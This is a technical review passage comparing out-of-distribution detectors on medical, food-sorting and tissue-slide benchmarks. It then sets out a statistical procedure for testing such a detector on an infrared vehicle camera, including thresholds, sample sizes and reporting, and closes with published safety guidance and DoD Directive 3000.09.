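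Some of the apparent effect of the sensor in an earlier comparison by the same three researchers was probably due to the network's weights. In ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues set their results beside OpenOOD's ImageNet scores. ASH, ReAct and the related SCALE led on photographs, while Gram, VIM and KNN led on the sorting machine's images. But with the newer comparison's ImageNet network, ASH does badly on photographs too, and Mahalanobis-type detectors lead there.

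### Worse than chance on surgical video

Most of the detectors in the table score below 60% on PhaKIR, and several are well below 50%. Gram has an AUROC of 14.2% on the near outliers and 12.2% on the far ones. Its published average for the task is higher, at 36.5%, because it scores 83.0% on the extreme outliers.

The classifier's choice of classes may explain MSP's 32.5% on the far outliers. Krumpl and colleagues inspected the outliers that PRISM most confidently accepted and found that frames with little sign of a surgical instrument tended to fall into a broad group of known frames without instruments. The far set includes pictures of the digestive tract with no surgical tools, which a network could correctly label "no instrument" with complete confidence. The vehicle system would have the same problem if its designers added an eleventh class for empty road, because the network might well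 assign a distant cow to that class.

The choice of network layers also matters. Krumpl and colleagues fitted layer weights like those of MDSEns on different sets of outliers. The fitted weights favoured early layers for some MIDOG outliers, middle layers for some PhaKIR outliers and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-outlier sets for ImageNet, SSB-hard and NINCO, led to different weights. Early layers respond to edges, colour and texture, so they probably reveal a different stain or endoscope better than late layers, whose features separate the known classes.

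With the extreme outliers included, PRISM's term for features outside the usual directions averages 95.7% on medical images but 76.4% on ImageNet when used alone. Its distance term alone gets 91.4% on medical images and 89.9% on ImageNet. These results also suggest that outliers on the medical sensors more often had features of a kind that known images lack, while outlying photographs more often had familiar features in unfamiliar combinations.

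None of this makes the medical problem solved, as the miss rates at 5% false alarms show.

| Detector | MIDOG near: AUROC | MIDOG near: missed | PhaKIR near: AUROC | PhaKIR near: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 76.2% | 78% | 85.4% | 75% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 83% | 77.0% | 69% |
| Gram | 83.2% | 95% | 14.2% | 99% |
| MDSEns | 90.6% | 22% | 97.1% | 21% |

On MIDOG, Gram has a respectable AUROC but misses as many outliers as random scores would. On PhaKIR, PRISM beats Residual by 8 AUROC points but misses more outliers at the threshold an operator would probably use. Only the detector exposed to outliers beforehand catches most of them, and Lee and Kang's experiments give good reason to doubt that it would do as well on outliers from a new source.

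The MIDOG near set consists of shifts between domains, so a detector does well on it by reacting to changes in appearance. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test penalises that reaction, so the two benchmarks differ on what a detector should reject.

### Sorting almonds from everything else

ICONIC-444 covers one industrial sensor, a line-scan camera that images objects as they fall in front of a blue backlight. Each pixel covers 56 micrometres. Its four tasks use 7 classes of almond, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 foods. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on two networks, with three training runs each. They tuned the detectors on 10,000 images from six non-food classes excluded from the test.

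They argue that no food-processing company would throw away 5% of its good product, so they also report misses at a 1% false-alarm rate. The figures are averages over the four tasks and both networks.

| Detector | Near missed, 5% false alarms | Near missed, 1% | Far missed, 5% | Far missed, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 36% | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| VIM | 45% | 67% | 32% | 57% |
| KNN | 44% | 66% | 34% | 58% |
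| OpenMax | 44% | 80% | 36% | 80% |
| MSP | 69% | 88% | 61% | 83% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% changes the detectors' ranking as well as their performance. In a ranking that includes results for photographs and artificial images, OpenMax, an older open-set detector, drops from fourth of 22 to thirteenth.

Gram leads at both thresholds, but it still misses some obvious outliers. On the almond task with a ResNet-18, it missed 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts, which look somewhat like almonds. It also missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which a person would spot at a glance.

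Gram's lead also depends on the network. In the later three-benchmark comparison, which included photographs among the outliers, its average AUROC on ICONIC-444 was 97.6% with the ResNet-18, 96.3% with a ConvNeXt and 88.8% with a compact transformer. PRISM's average stayed between 94.7% and 96.6%.

### Tissue slides and a general-purpose model

A hospital or factory without enough labelled images might prefer a vision-language model that needs no training on its classes. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors on one such model, CLIP, without altering it. For photographs, the known images came from 100 ImageNet classes. For microscope slides of bowel tissue, they came from five tissue types in the NCT-CRC collection, with other tissue types as outliers. A second tissue test, CRC-VAL, used the same classes but images from different scanners and hospitals.

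| Detector (AUROC) | Photographs, iNaturalist outliers | Tissue (NCT-CRC) | Tissue, other scanners (CRC-VAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% | 67.7% |
| MCM | 97.7% | 31.2% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| MSP | 87.9% | 29.9% | 34.9% |

MCM, one of the best detectors for photographs, ranks tissue almost backwards. That fits the account of level and sharpness, since MCM depends on one class name standing out, and CLIP may not match any tissue name clearly. Reversing MSP's scores on NCT-CRC would give a usable 70.1%, but only someone with labelled outliers would know to do it. (Energy's 98.5% is a surprise after its near-random results in De la Jara and colleagues' zero-shot test on the full ImageNet. The number of classes and the scaling of the logits are possible reasons.)

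Each of these tests used 250 known images and 250 outliers, so a single AUROC of 80% has a standard error of about 2 points. That is small enough to establish the reversals but too large to separate Mahalanobis from the runner-up on NCT-CRC, which scored 78.8%.

Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to label a small sample from the place where the system will run, measure each detector's AUROC $A$ on it, and combine the detectors with weights of

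$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

A detector that scores 0.80 gets a weight of 0.6, and one that scores 0.31 gets a weight of zero. On new NCT-CRC images, combining all nine detectors with equal weights gave an AUROC of 68.6%, and the new weights raised it to 78.7%.

The full system, SABRE, adds three language-model agents that decide which two or three detectors to run on each image. It reached 76.3%, while choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 76.6%, so the benefit came from the labels and the agents' choices added nothing measurable. The best single detector did better still, at 79.9%. Wisell and Sekeh object that an operator can't know in advance which detector that will be, but the labelled sample already ranks the detectors, so the obvious baseline would be to keep only the top-ranked one. Just 50 labelled images were enough to give four of the nine detectors a weight of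 zero.

A larger version of CLIP also helped. On the NCT-CRC test images, the best detector's score rose from 79.6% to 85.9% and the worst detector's from 32.9% to 49.6%. At least some of the reversal on tissue therefore came from the smaller model's weakness rather than from a fixed property of microscope slides.

### Which causes have evidence behind them

**Settings tuned on photographs** can't explain most of these failures. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for each benchmark, and ASH and ReAct still did poorly on medical images. MSP and RMDS, which have no settings to tune, fell just as far. Retuning may well have improved some results, but we can't tell by how much without a comparison against the photograph settings.

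**Features learned from photographs** are a more plausible explanation. The almond task provides a direct test, because Krumpl and colleagues trained the same ConvNeXt network both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. The table shows AUROC on near outliers.

| Detector | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gram | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| KNN | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| ATS | 81.3% | 86.9% |
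| MSP | 73.1% | 87.7% |
| SCALE | 69.4% | 82.5% |
| VIM | 62.2% | 93.2% |

All six detectors improved with pretraining, and VIM moved from last to second. Pretraining can change how detectors rank, but on this evidence it mostly helps. The one warning sign is that Gram missed 40% of non-food objects, up from 22%.

Without further training, the pretrained CLIP model named the right almond class only 35% of the time, even with improved prompts, and MCM's AUROC on near outliers was 43.7%. A method that adapted CLIP with a few almond images reached 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 73.7%. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 95.5% of almonds correctly.

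**The number of known classes** seems to strongly affect which detectors perform best. The leading detectors change between the four ICONIC-444 tasks, even though all four use the same camera and backlight. The AUROCs for these tasks come from the three-benchmark comparison, where the outliers include photographs.

| Detector | Almonds (7 classes) | Wheat (12) | Kernels (29) | All foods (324) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
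| Gram | 97.8% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 89.0% |
| Residual | 96.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 54.7% |
| ASH (version S) | 66.9% | 61.4% | 84.7% | 94.7% |
| Energy | 64.5% | 26.1% | 84.4% | 94.1% |

Energy is poor and Residual is excellent with a handful of classes, but the reverse is true with 324. These tasks don't isolate the effect of class count, because they also differ in how similar the classes are and how many training images each class has. The sensor is the same throughout, so it can't explain the reversal. For a ten-class vehicle system, this result is a stronger reason not to copy the detectors that lead on ImageNet than anything about infrared light.

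Krumpl and colleagues suggest a mechanism. They found that the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within each class was 3.67 for the 324 foods and 1.31 for ImageNet. Tight, well-separated clusters suit detectors that measure distances. ReAct relies on outliers having unusually high activations, but in the sorting machine the activations of foods and non-foods largely overlapped, so ReAct had little to cap. This evidence is a correlation across two datasets and two different networks, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

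**Small training sets** lower performance, but their effect on detector rankings is less clear. When Krumpl and colleagues cut the almond training set step by step, classification got worse and so did detection, especially of other foods and non-foods. They reported the average over all detectors, which doesn't show whether the rankings changed. Tajwar and colleagues provide better evidence that rankings can change, since the Mahalanobis detector lost most of its wins in their tests when training data were scarce.

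**Noise** has been tested only artificially, by Krumpl and colleagues, who added random Gaussian noise to the almond test images at five strengths. Detection usually got worse, but at the two highest strengths KNN got better at rejecting everything except other foods. Because noise can affect detectors differently, a ranking from clean images may not hold on a noisy sensor.

**A background that reveals which collection an image came from** is the cause most likely to make a detector look better than it is. In ICONIC-444, foods and non-foods fall in front of the same blue light, which is absent from the photographs. Gram missed 36% of the other foods but none of the photographs. Krumpl and colleagues trained a network to identify the type of almond from images with the almonds masked out, and it was only 19% accurate. This shows that the background doesn't reveal the type of almond, but it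 doesn't test what the detectors use to reject photographs.

The vehicle team could easily build this fault into its own data. Suppose it films the ten known classes on a motorway in summer, when the road is warm and bright in infrared, and films snowploughs at a depot in winter, when the ground is cold and dark. A detector that measured only the brightness of the ground would have an AUROC close to 1. On a winter road it could not tell buses from snowploughs, because both would be on cold ground, and with a threshold set on the summer images it would reject nearly all the buses.

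### Infrared, radar and sonar

None of these studies used an infrared, radar or sonar sensor, or an underwater camera, so they don't measure how well a ranking of detectors transfers to a military or underwater system. De la Jara and colleagues came closest to testing an overhead sensor by using EuroSAT, but their outliers were ordinary photographs.

The artificial noise in the almond test is also a poor substitute for radar noise. Radar and sonar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by reflections interfering with one another. In a radar intensity image without averaging, the standard deviation of the brightness across a uniform field equals the mean. The strongest noise in the almond test had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is a fifth of the mean for a surface at half brightness. Speckle is also stronger in brighter parts of the image, while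 the noise added in the almond test was equally strong everywhere.

Many infrared cameras record far more brightness levels than a screen can show, so they rescale each frame to 256 shades of grey. A hot object entering the frame can therefore reduce the contrast between other objects whose temperatures haven't changed. Suppose the temperatures in view range from 5°C to 45°C, with the road at 10°C and a bus at 20°C. The bus is then about 64 shades brighter than the road. If a lorry with an exhaust at 205°C drives into the frame, the camera has to spread the same 256 shades over 200 degrees, and the difference between bus and road shrinks to about 13 shades.

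Detectors that read early layers, such as Gram, MDSEns and PRISM, are probably the most affected when a camera rescales every frame. These three have some of the best results on medical and industrial images, but the sorting machine had steady lighting, and its operators checked the camera against a white reference target. With per-frame rescaling, the sensitivity that helps these detectors catch a different stain or a piece of glass could also make them reject a bus because a hot lorry is next to it.

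## Testing a detector for a new sensor

No published ranking covers the vehicle team's infrared camera, so the team has to measure its detector's error rates itself. Before collecting any outliers, the team should write down what the detector must do. Otherwise it will be tempted to define outliers as whatever the detector happens to catch.

### State the conditions and the required response

Safety engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that safety claims hold only inside that domain. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, their example, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. A detector that compares inputs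 with the training data may flag both, although the Chinese sign means that the car is in the wrong place and the rare European one means that the training set has a gap.

Suppose the vehicle team's domain is a fixed camera, vehicles 30 to 100 metres away, air temperatures from −10°C to 30°C and visibility above 200 metres. A thermometer and a visibility meter can check the temperature and visibility limits more reliably than any detector. In dense fog, the system can send every image to a person without computing a score.

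Conditions also vary within the domain, and the team can borrow a distinction from MSTAR, a US military programme of the 1990s on recognising vehicles in radar images. Ross and colleagues, who designed experiments for its public images in 1998, separated standard operating conditions, which stay close to the training data, from extended ones, which differ from it in specified ways. A common standard test trains on vehicles seen from 17° above the horizontal and tests at 15°. A common extended test uses images taken at 30°, and others use tanks fitted with different equipment.

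| | Standard: dry, clean lens, 0°C to 20°C | Extended: rain, dirty lens, hot road |
|---|---|---|
| **Known vehicle** | accept; at most 5% false alarms | accept; at most 20% false alarms |
| **Any other object** | reject; at most 40% misses for each type | reject; at most 40% misses for each type |

All four cells need images, or a detector could pass the test by recognising the weather.

The numbers in the cells follow advice from Hodge and colleagues to specify a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". These numbers depend partly on how many vehicles the operator's reviewers can check. If 10,000 vehicles pass each day and reviewers can check 600, a 5% false alarm rate, or about 500 a day, is close to their limit.

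The team must also decide what counts as one decision. A vehicle might appear in 50 frames as it passes the camera. If each frame of a known vehicle had an independent 5% chance of reaching the threshold, a system that raised an alarm whenever any frame reached it would flag 92% of known vehicles. Frames from the same pass resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. The vehicle team therefore scores each pass by the median of its frame scores and counts errors per pass.

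### List outliers by cause

Hodge and colleagues sort changes in the input by cause, and their causes make a useful checklist for testing a detector. A tester who only considers what else might appear on the road will think of snowploughs and cows, but not of a loose camera mount.

| Cause | Example for the vehicle system | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Object outside the ten classes | snowplough, camper van, cow | reject |
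| Object too rare or dangerous to film | burning car | reject |
| Weather harsher than the designers expected | heavy rain, very hot road | accept until visibility falls below the limit |
| Sensor or software fault | blurred lens, vibrating mount, temperatures in the wrong units | accept mild cases, reject severe ones |
| Camera moved | new height or angle | reject until the team retests |
| System used somewhere else | motorway camera moved to a farm track | reject until the team retests |
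| Known vehicle in a new setting | bus in a tunnel with warm walls | accept |

The team might add deliberate concealment, such as an insulating cover over an engine. People who maintain the road will know of other objects that a machine-learning team wouldn't think of.

The entries for faults and weather need measurable limits. For example, "severe blur" could mean blur at which the classifier's accuracy on known vehicles falls below 80%. Without such a limit, two testers could label the same blurred image of a bus differently and get different miss rates from the same detector.

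### Where the examples can come from

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Classes held out of training | whether the method notices a new vehicle on the right sensor | how the final ten-class network behaves, or anything about objects that aren't vehicles |
| New collection on the same camera | miss rates for the types and conditions filmed | miss rates for types nobody thought to film |
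| Simulation | how misses change as one property varies | miss rates on real images |
| Public datasets | gross failures, cheaply | performance on outliers from the team's own sensor |
| Random sample from a trial run | the base rate, and types missing from the list | precise miss rates, unless the sample is very large |

Holding out two of the ten classes at a time takes only computing time. Known images and outliers come from the same sessions, so the detector can't distinguish them by traces of resizing or by ground temperature. But each split produces a different classifier, and a network trained without tractors may have features that make tractors easier or harder to detect than snowploughs will be for the final network.

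Simulation can show where a detector starts to fail. With a thermal model, the team can keep a snowplough's shape fixed and lower its engine temperature from 80°C to 20°C in steps, then film real ploughs near the temperature where the simulated misses begin. Image generators are another option. Hodge and colleagues describe Dream-Box, which uses a diffusion model to create outlier objects as visible images, so people can look at the ones a detector gets wrong. But colour photographs don't record temperature, so a generator trained on them may get the temperature of a plough blade wrong.

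FodFoM makes some of its training outliers by blurring the known object out of a picture and leaving the background. The vehicle team could test their detector the same way, by blurring the bus out of an image and scoring it again. If the outlier score barely changes, it probably depends mostly on the road in the background.

A detector's failure on a public dataset is stronger evidence than its success. Missing half the house cats in a public infrared collection would be a serious warning, but the detector might catch all of them only because the images come from a camera with a different contrast.

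The trial run is the only source in the table that can reveal an outlier type nobody listed, but it is slow. If 1% of passes are outliers, the team must label about 5,900 random passes to find 59 outliers. Labelling only the rejected passes would be much quicker, but it would leave out every outlier the detector missed.

The team should check the outliers, whatever their source, for known vehicles and file artefacts before using them. It should also check the labels of the training images. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and others, who ran 20 detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels. Detection clearly got worse overall, in ways that were hard to predict.

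### Split by collection event

The team should divide its data by collection event, such as one camera at one site on one day, and keep all frames from an event in the same set. Dividing the frames at random would put frames of the same bus in both the training set and the test set. A bus that drives the same route daily can appear in several events, so the team can use its fleet number to keep all its passes in one set.

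| Set | Known vehicles | Outliers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 passes, 30 site-days | none | train the classifier and fit the detectors |
| Development | 200 passes, 4 site-days | 40 quad bikes and horseboxes | choose a detector and its settings |
| Threshold | 400 passes, 8 site-days | none | set the threshold |
| Final test | 450 passes, 12 site-days | 200 snowploughs, camper vans and animals | measure the error rates once |

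The final test uses different types of outliers from those used in development, because testing on more quad bikes, like those in the development set, would hide the kind of performance loss that Lee and Kang measured on new sources.

Someone outside the development team should hold the final test set. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify the model before deployment, and for a verification set that the developers can't use during training.

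### Choose a detector

A shortlist of about five detectors is enough if they use different evidence. The vehicle team might try MSP, the largest logit, the nearest-neighbour detector, the Mahalanobis detector with features scaled to equal length, and Gram. The team would run them all on the development set and compare their miss rates at 5% false alarms, type by type. AUROC can break ties.

The winner's development result will overstate how good it is. With 40 outliers and a true miss rate of 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points. If all five detectors were equally good and their errors independent, the lowest of the five measured rates would on average be 8 points below the true rate. Testing them on the same images makes their errors similar, which shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it. The final outliers therefore must not be used to choose the detector.

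### Set the threshold on known vehicles

The team now scores the 400 known passes in the threshold set and puts the threshold at the 20th highest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives 95% ranges for the actual rate for three sizes of threshold set. The last column shows how these ranges affect detector A from the earlier example, which misses 65% of outliers when the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

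| Known passes | False-alarm rate | Detector A's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 81% to 51% |
| 400 | 3.1% to 7.3% | 73% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 70% to 60% |

If two teams follow the same procedure with the same detector and 100 known passes each, one might miss half of its outliers and the other four fifths.

A team that must be 95% sure its false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs a stricter threshold. With 100 known passes, it has to use the second-highest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of only 2%. With 1,000, it can use the 39th-highest score, which gives an expected rate of 3.9%. With fewer than 59, the team can't be 95% sure of meeting the limit even if it rejects only passes that score at least as high as the highest-scoring known pass.

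These figures all assume that passes are independent. The 400 passes come from only eight site-days, and vehicles filmed on the same cold morning may all score a little high. Comparing the false-alarm rate across days shows how serious this is. If the rate ranges from 1% on one day to 15% on another, adding days will help much more than adding passes per day.

### How many outliers the test needs

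Suppose the detector misses none of $n$ independent outliers. If its true miss rate were $m$, the chance of that result would be $(1-m)^n$. The test supports a miss rate of at most $m$ at 95% confidence once this chance is no more than 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)}$$

For $m = 5\%$ the answer is 59 outliers, and for 1% it is 299. Allowing a few misses requires more outliers.

| Misses allowed | To support at most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
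|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to pick a row of the table before the test. If it films 59 outliers, sees one miss and then films 34 more, it gets a second chance to pass, which the table doesn't account for.

Small tests are also hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 2%, below the 5% limit, detects all 59 outliers in a 59-outlier test only 30% of the time. If the test uses 124 outliers and allows two misses, the same detector passes 55% of the time.

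The outliers must also be of the type named in the claim. Fifty-nine outliers spread over ten types support the 5% figure for that mixture only. Detecting all six cattle in a test supports only the claim that the miss rate for cattle is at most 39%. A team that tests five types but claims success only for those that pass has five chances to pass by luck. To be 95% sure that every claim is true, it needs to test 90 outliers of each type with no misses.

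Given how many outliers published detectors miss, few teams will need the zero-miss rule for objects that resemble their known classes. They will need an interval around a measured rate. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. For a measured miss rate $\hat m$ on $n$ outliers, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat m + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

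If the detector misses 21 of 60 snowploughs, the measured rate is 35% and the interval runs from 24% to 48%.

### Why 600 frames may count as 12

Suppose the team films 12 snowploughs for 50 frames each and scores every frame separately. It has 600 outlier images, but if the detector misses one frame of a plough it will probably miss the next. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between misses on two frames of the same vehicle. With $v$ vehicles and $f$ frames of each, the effective number of independent outliers is about

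$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{v f}{1 + (f-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number | Miss rate supported if the detector misses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 174 | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 56 | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 18% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective sample size by more than two thirds. When the detector misses nothing, the results contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation $\rho$, so it is safer to use the number of vehicles as the sample size. Similarly, a herd of sixty cows crossing the road is closer to one example than to sixty.

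If the county owns fewer than 60 snowploughs and only 12 ever use the road, the team should film all 12 on several days each. Its claim would then cover every plough that matters for this road, and the remaining uncertainty would be about weather and load. To make a claim about snowploughs in general, the team would also need to film ploughs from other depots.

### Test once and report

The independent tester now runs the frozen classifier, detector and threshold on the final test set. The results below are invented, but a real report could use the same format. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

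| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ten-class classifier version 3; camera model, firmware and site |
| Detector | nearest neighbours, median score per pass |
| Threshold | 20th highest score of 400 known passes, standard conditions |
| False alarms, standard | 17 of 300: 5.7% (3.6% to 8.9%) |
| False alarms, extended | 33 of 150: 22% (16% to 29%) |
| Known class with most false alarms | excavators, standard conditions: 6 of 20 |
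| Known vehicles accepted with a wrong label, standard | 9 of 300 |
| Snowploughs missed, standard | 21 of 60: 35% (24% to 48%) |
| Snowploughs missed, rain | 5 of 20: 25% (11% to 47%) |
| Camper vans missed, standard | 33 of 60: 55% (42% to 67%) |
| Cattle and horses missed, standard | 3 of 60: 5% (2% to 14%) |
| **Worst outlier type** | camper vans |
| Independence | every outlier a different vehicle, or an animal filmed on its own |
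| Assumed base rate | 1% of passes: half snowploughs, a quarter camper vans, a quarter animals |
| At that base rate, standard conditions | 11% of alarms are right; 1 accepted pass in 290 is an outlier |
| **Not tested** | forklifts, burning vehicles, covered engines, camper vans or animals in rain |
| Retest if | the classifier, camera, site, class list or use changes |

The form leaves out an overall miss rate because readers could quote it out of context. The average over the three types filmed in standard conditions would be 32%, which would hide the miss rate for camper vans. De la Jara and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst case.

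This detector fails its requirement. The team allowed at most 40% misses for each type, and the whole interval for the camper van miss rate is above that. The measured false alarm rate in extended conditions is 22%, which exceeds the 20% limit, but the true rate could be above or below the limit.

The obvious fix is to photograph more camper vans and add them to the classifier as an eleventh class. But once the developers have studied the 33 missed vans, those images become development data, and the revised system needs a new final test. A better score on the old test might show only that the team had fixed the errors on those particular vans. Each new test also gives an unacceptable detector another chance to pass. If that chance is 5% per test, the detector has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two tests.

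### What an alarm tells the operator

An alarm means the pass got an unusual score. In standard conditions, with the assumed base rate, it raises the probability of an outlier from 1% to about 11%, so buses and vans will still cause most alarms. In rain, if the only outliers were snowploughs and they made up 1% of passes, about 3% of alarms would be correct. The operator can't tell from an alarm whether the classifier's label is wrong or what the object is. A run of alarms on ordinary buses is a reason to check the lens.

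The absence of an alarm supports a weaker conclusion than an alarm does. In standard conditions, it lowers the probability that an object is one of the tested outliers from 1% to about 0.35%. This result does not cover forklifts or burning cars, which were not tested. The classifier's label may also be wrong when there is no alarm, since the detector accepted nine known vehicles that the classifier had mislabeled.

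The operator needs a planned response to each alarm. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention, a safe fallback and updates to the data or the model as possible responses. For a traffic count, the fallback might be to record "unknown vehicle". After an alarm, a barrier that opens for fire engines should probably stay shut until a person has looked.

### When to test again

Retraining the classifier changes its features and logits, even if the ten classes stay the same, so every error rate on the form lapses. The same is true when engineers compress the network to run on a smaller chip. De la Jara and colleagues call for a fresh evaluation whenever the known data or the underlying model changes. For the vehicle system, the list should also include

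- a new camera, lens or firmware version, or a change in how the camera rescales brightness
- a new site, viewing angle or season
- an added or deleted class
- a new use with different costs, such as opening a barrier instead of counting traffic
- an outlier type in the operating log that isn't on the form
- a rejection rate outside the range seen during the trial.

Some changes need less than a full test. After a lens is cleaned or replaced with an identical one, the team can score a few hundred new known passes and see whether about 5% exceed the threshold. If so, it can keep using the detector with some confidence that the false-alarm rate has not changed. It should still run a few snowploughs past the camera to check for misses.

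If the rejection rate jumps or drops, the team should check for drift before anyone touches the threshold.

### What published guidance requires

In their review, Hodge and colleagues organise their non-binding recommendations around the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the model fails its independent tests, the developers go back to collect data or revise the requirements. Before deployment, they also need a monitoring plan and an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix the cause. Hodge and colleagues leave the acceptable error rates to the developers.

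The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is binding within the department. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, such as a road camera, but it would apply if the department put the camera's classifier in a weapon that chose which vehicles to attack.

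The directive doesn't mention out-of-distribution detectors or set any error rate. Several of its requirements nevertheless concern the same problems.

- **Realistic tests.** Developmental and operational testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations.
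- **Limits on use.** A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other operating constraints must end it or ask the operator for more input.
- **Changes.** After initial operational testing, further changes must go through appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features haven't degraded.
- **Monitoring.** The service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in design or environment calls for more testing.

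Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify and address changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems under human supervision don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

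The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets, which would be like a detector rejecting every input.

These requirements come from the January 2023 version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone working under the directive should check for a newer version.
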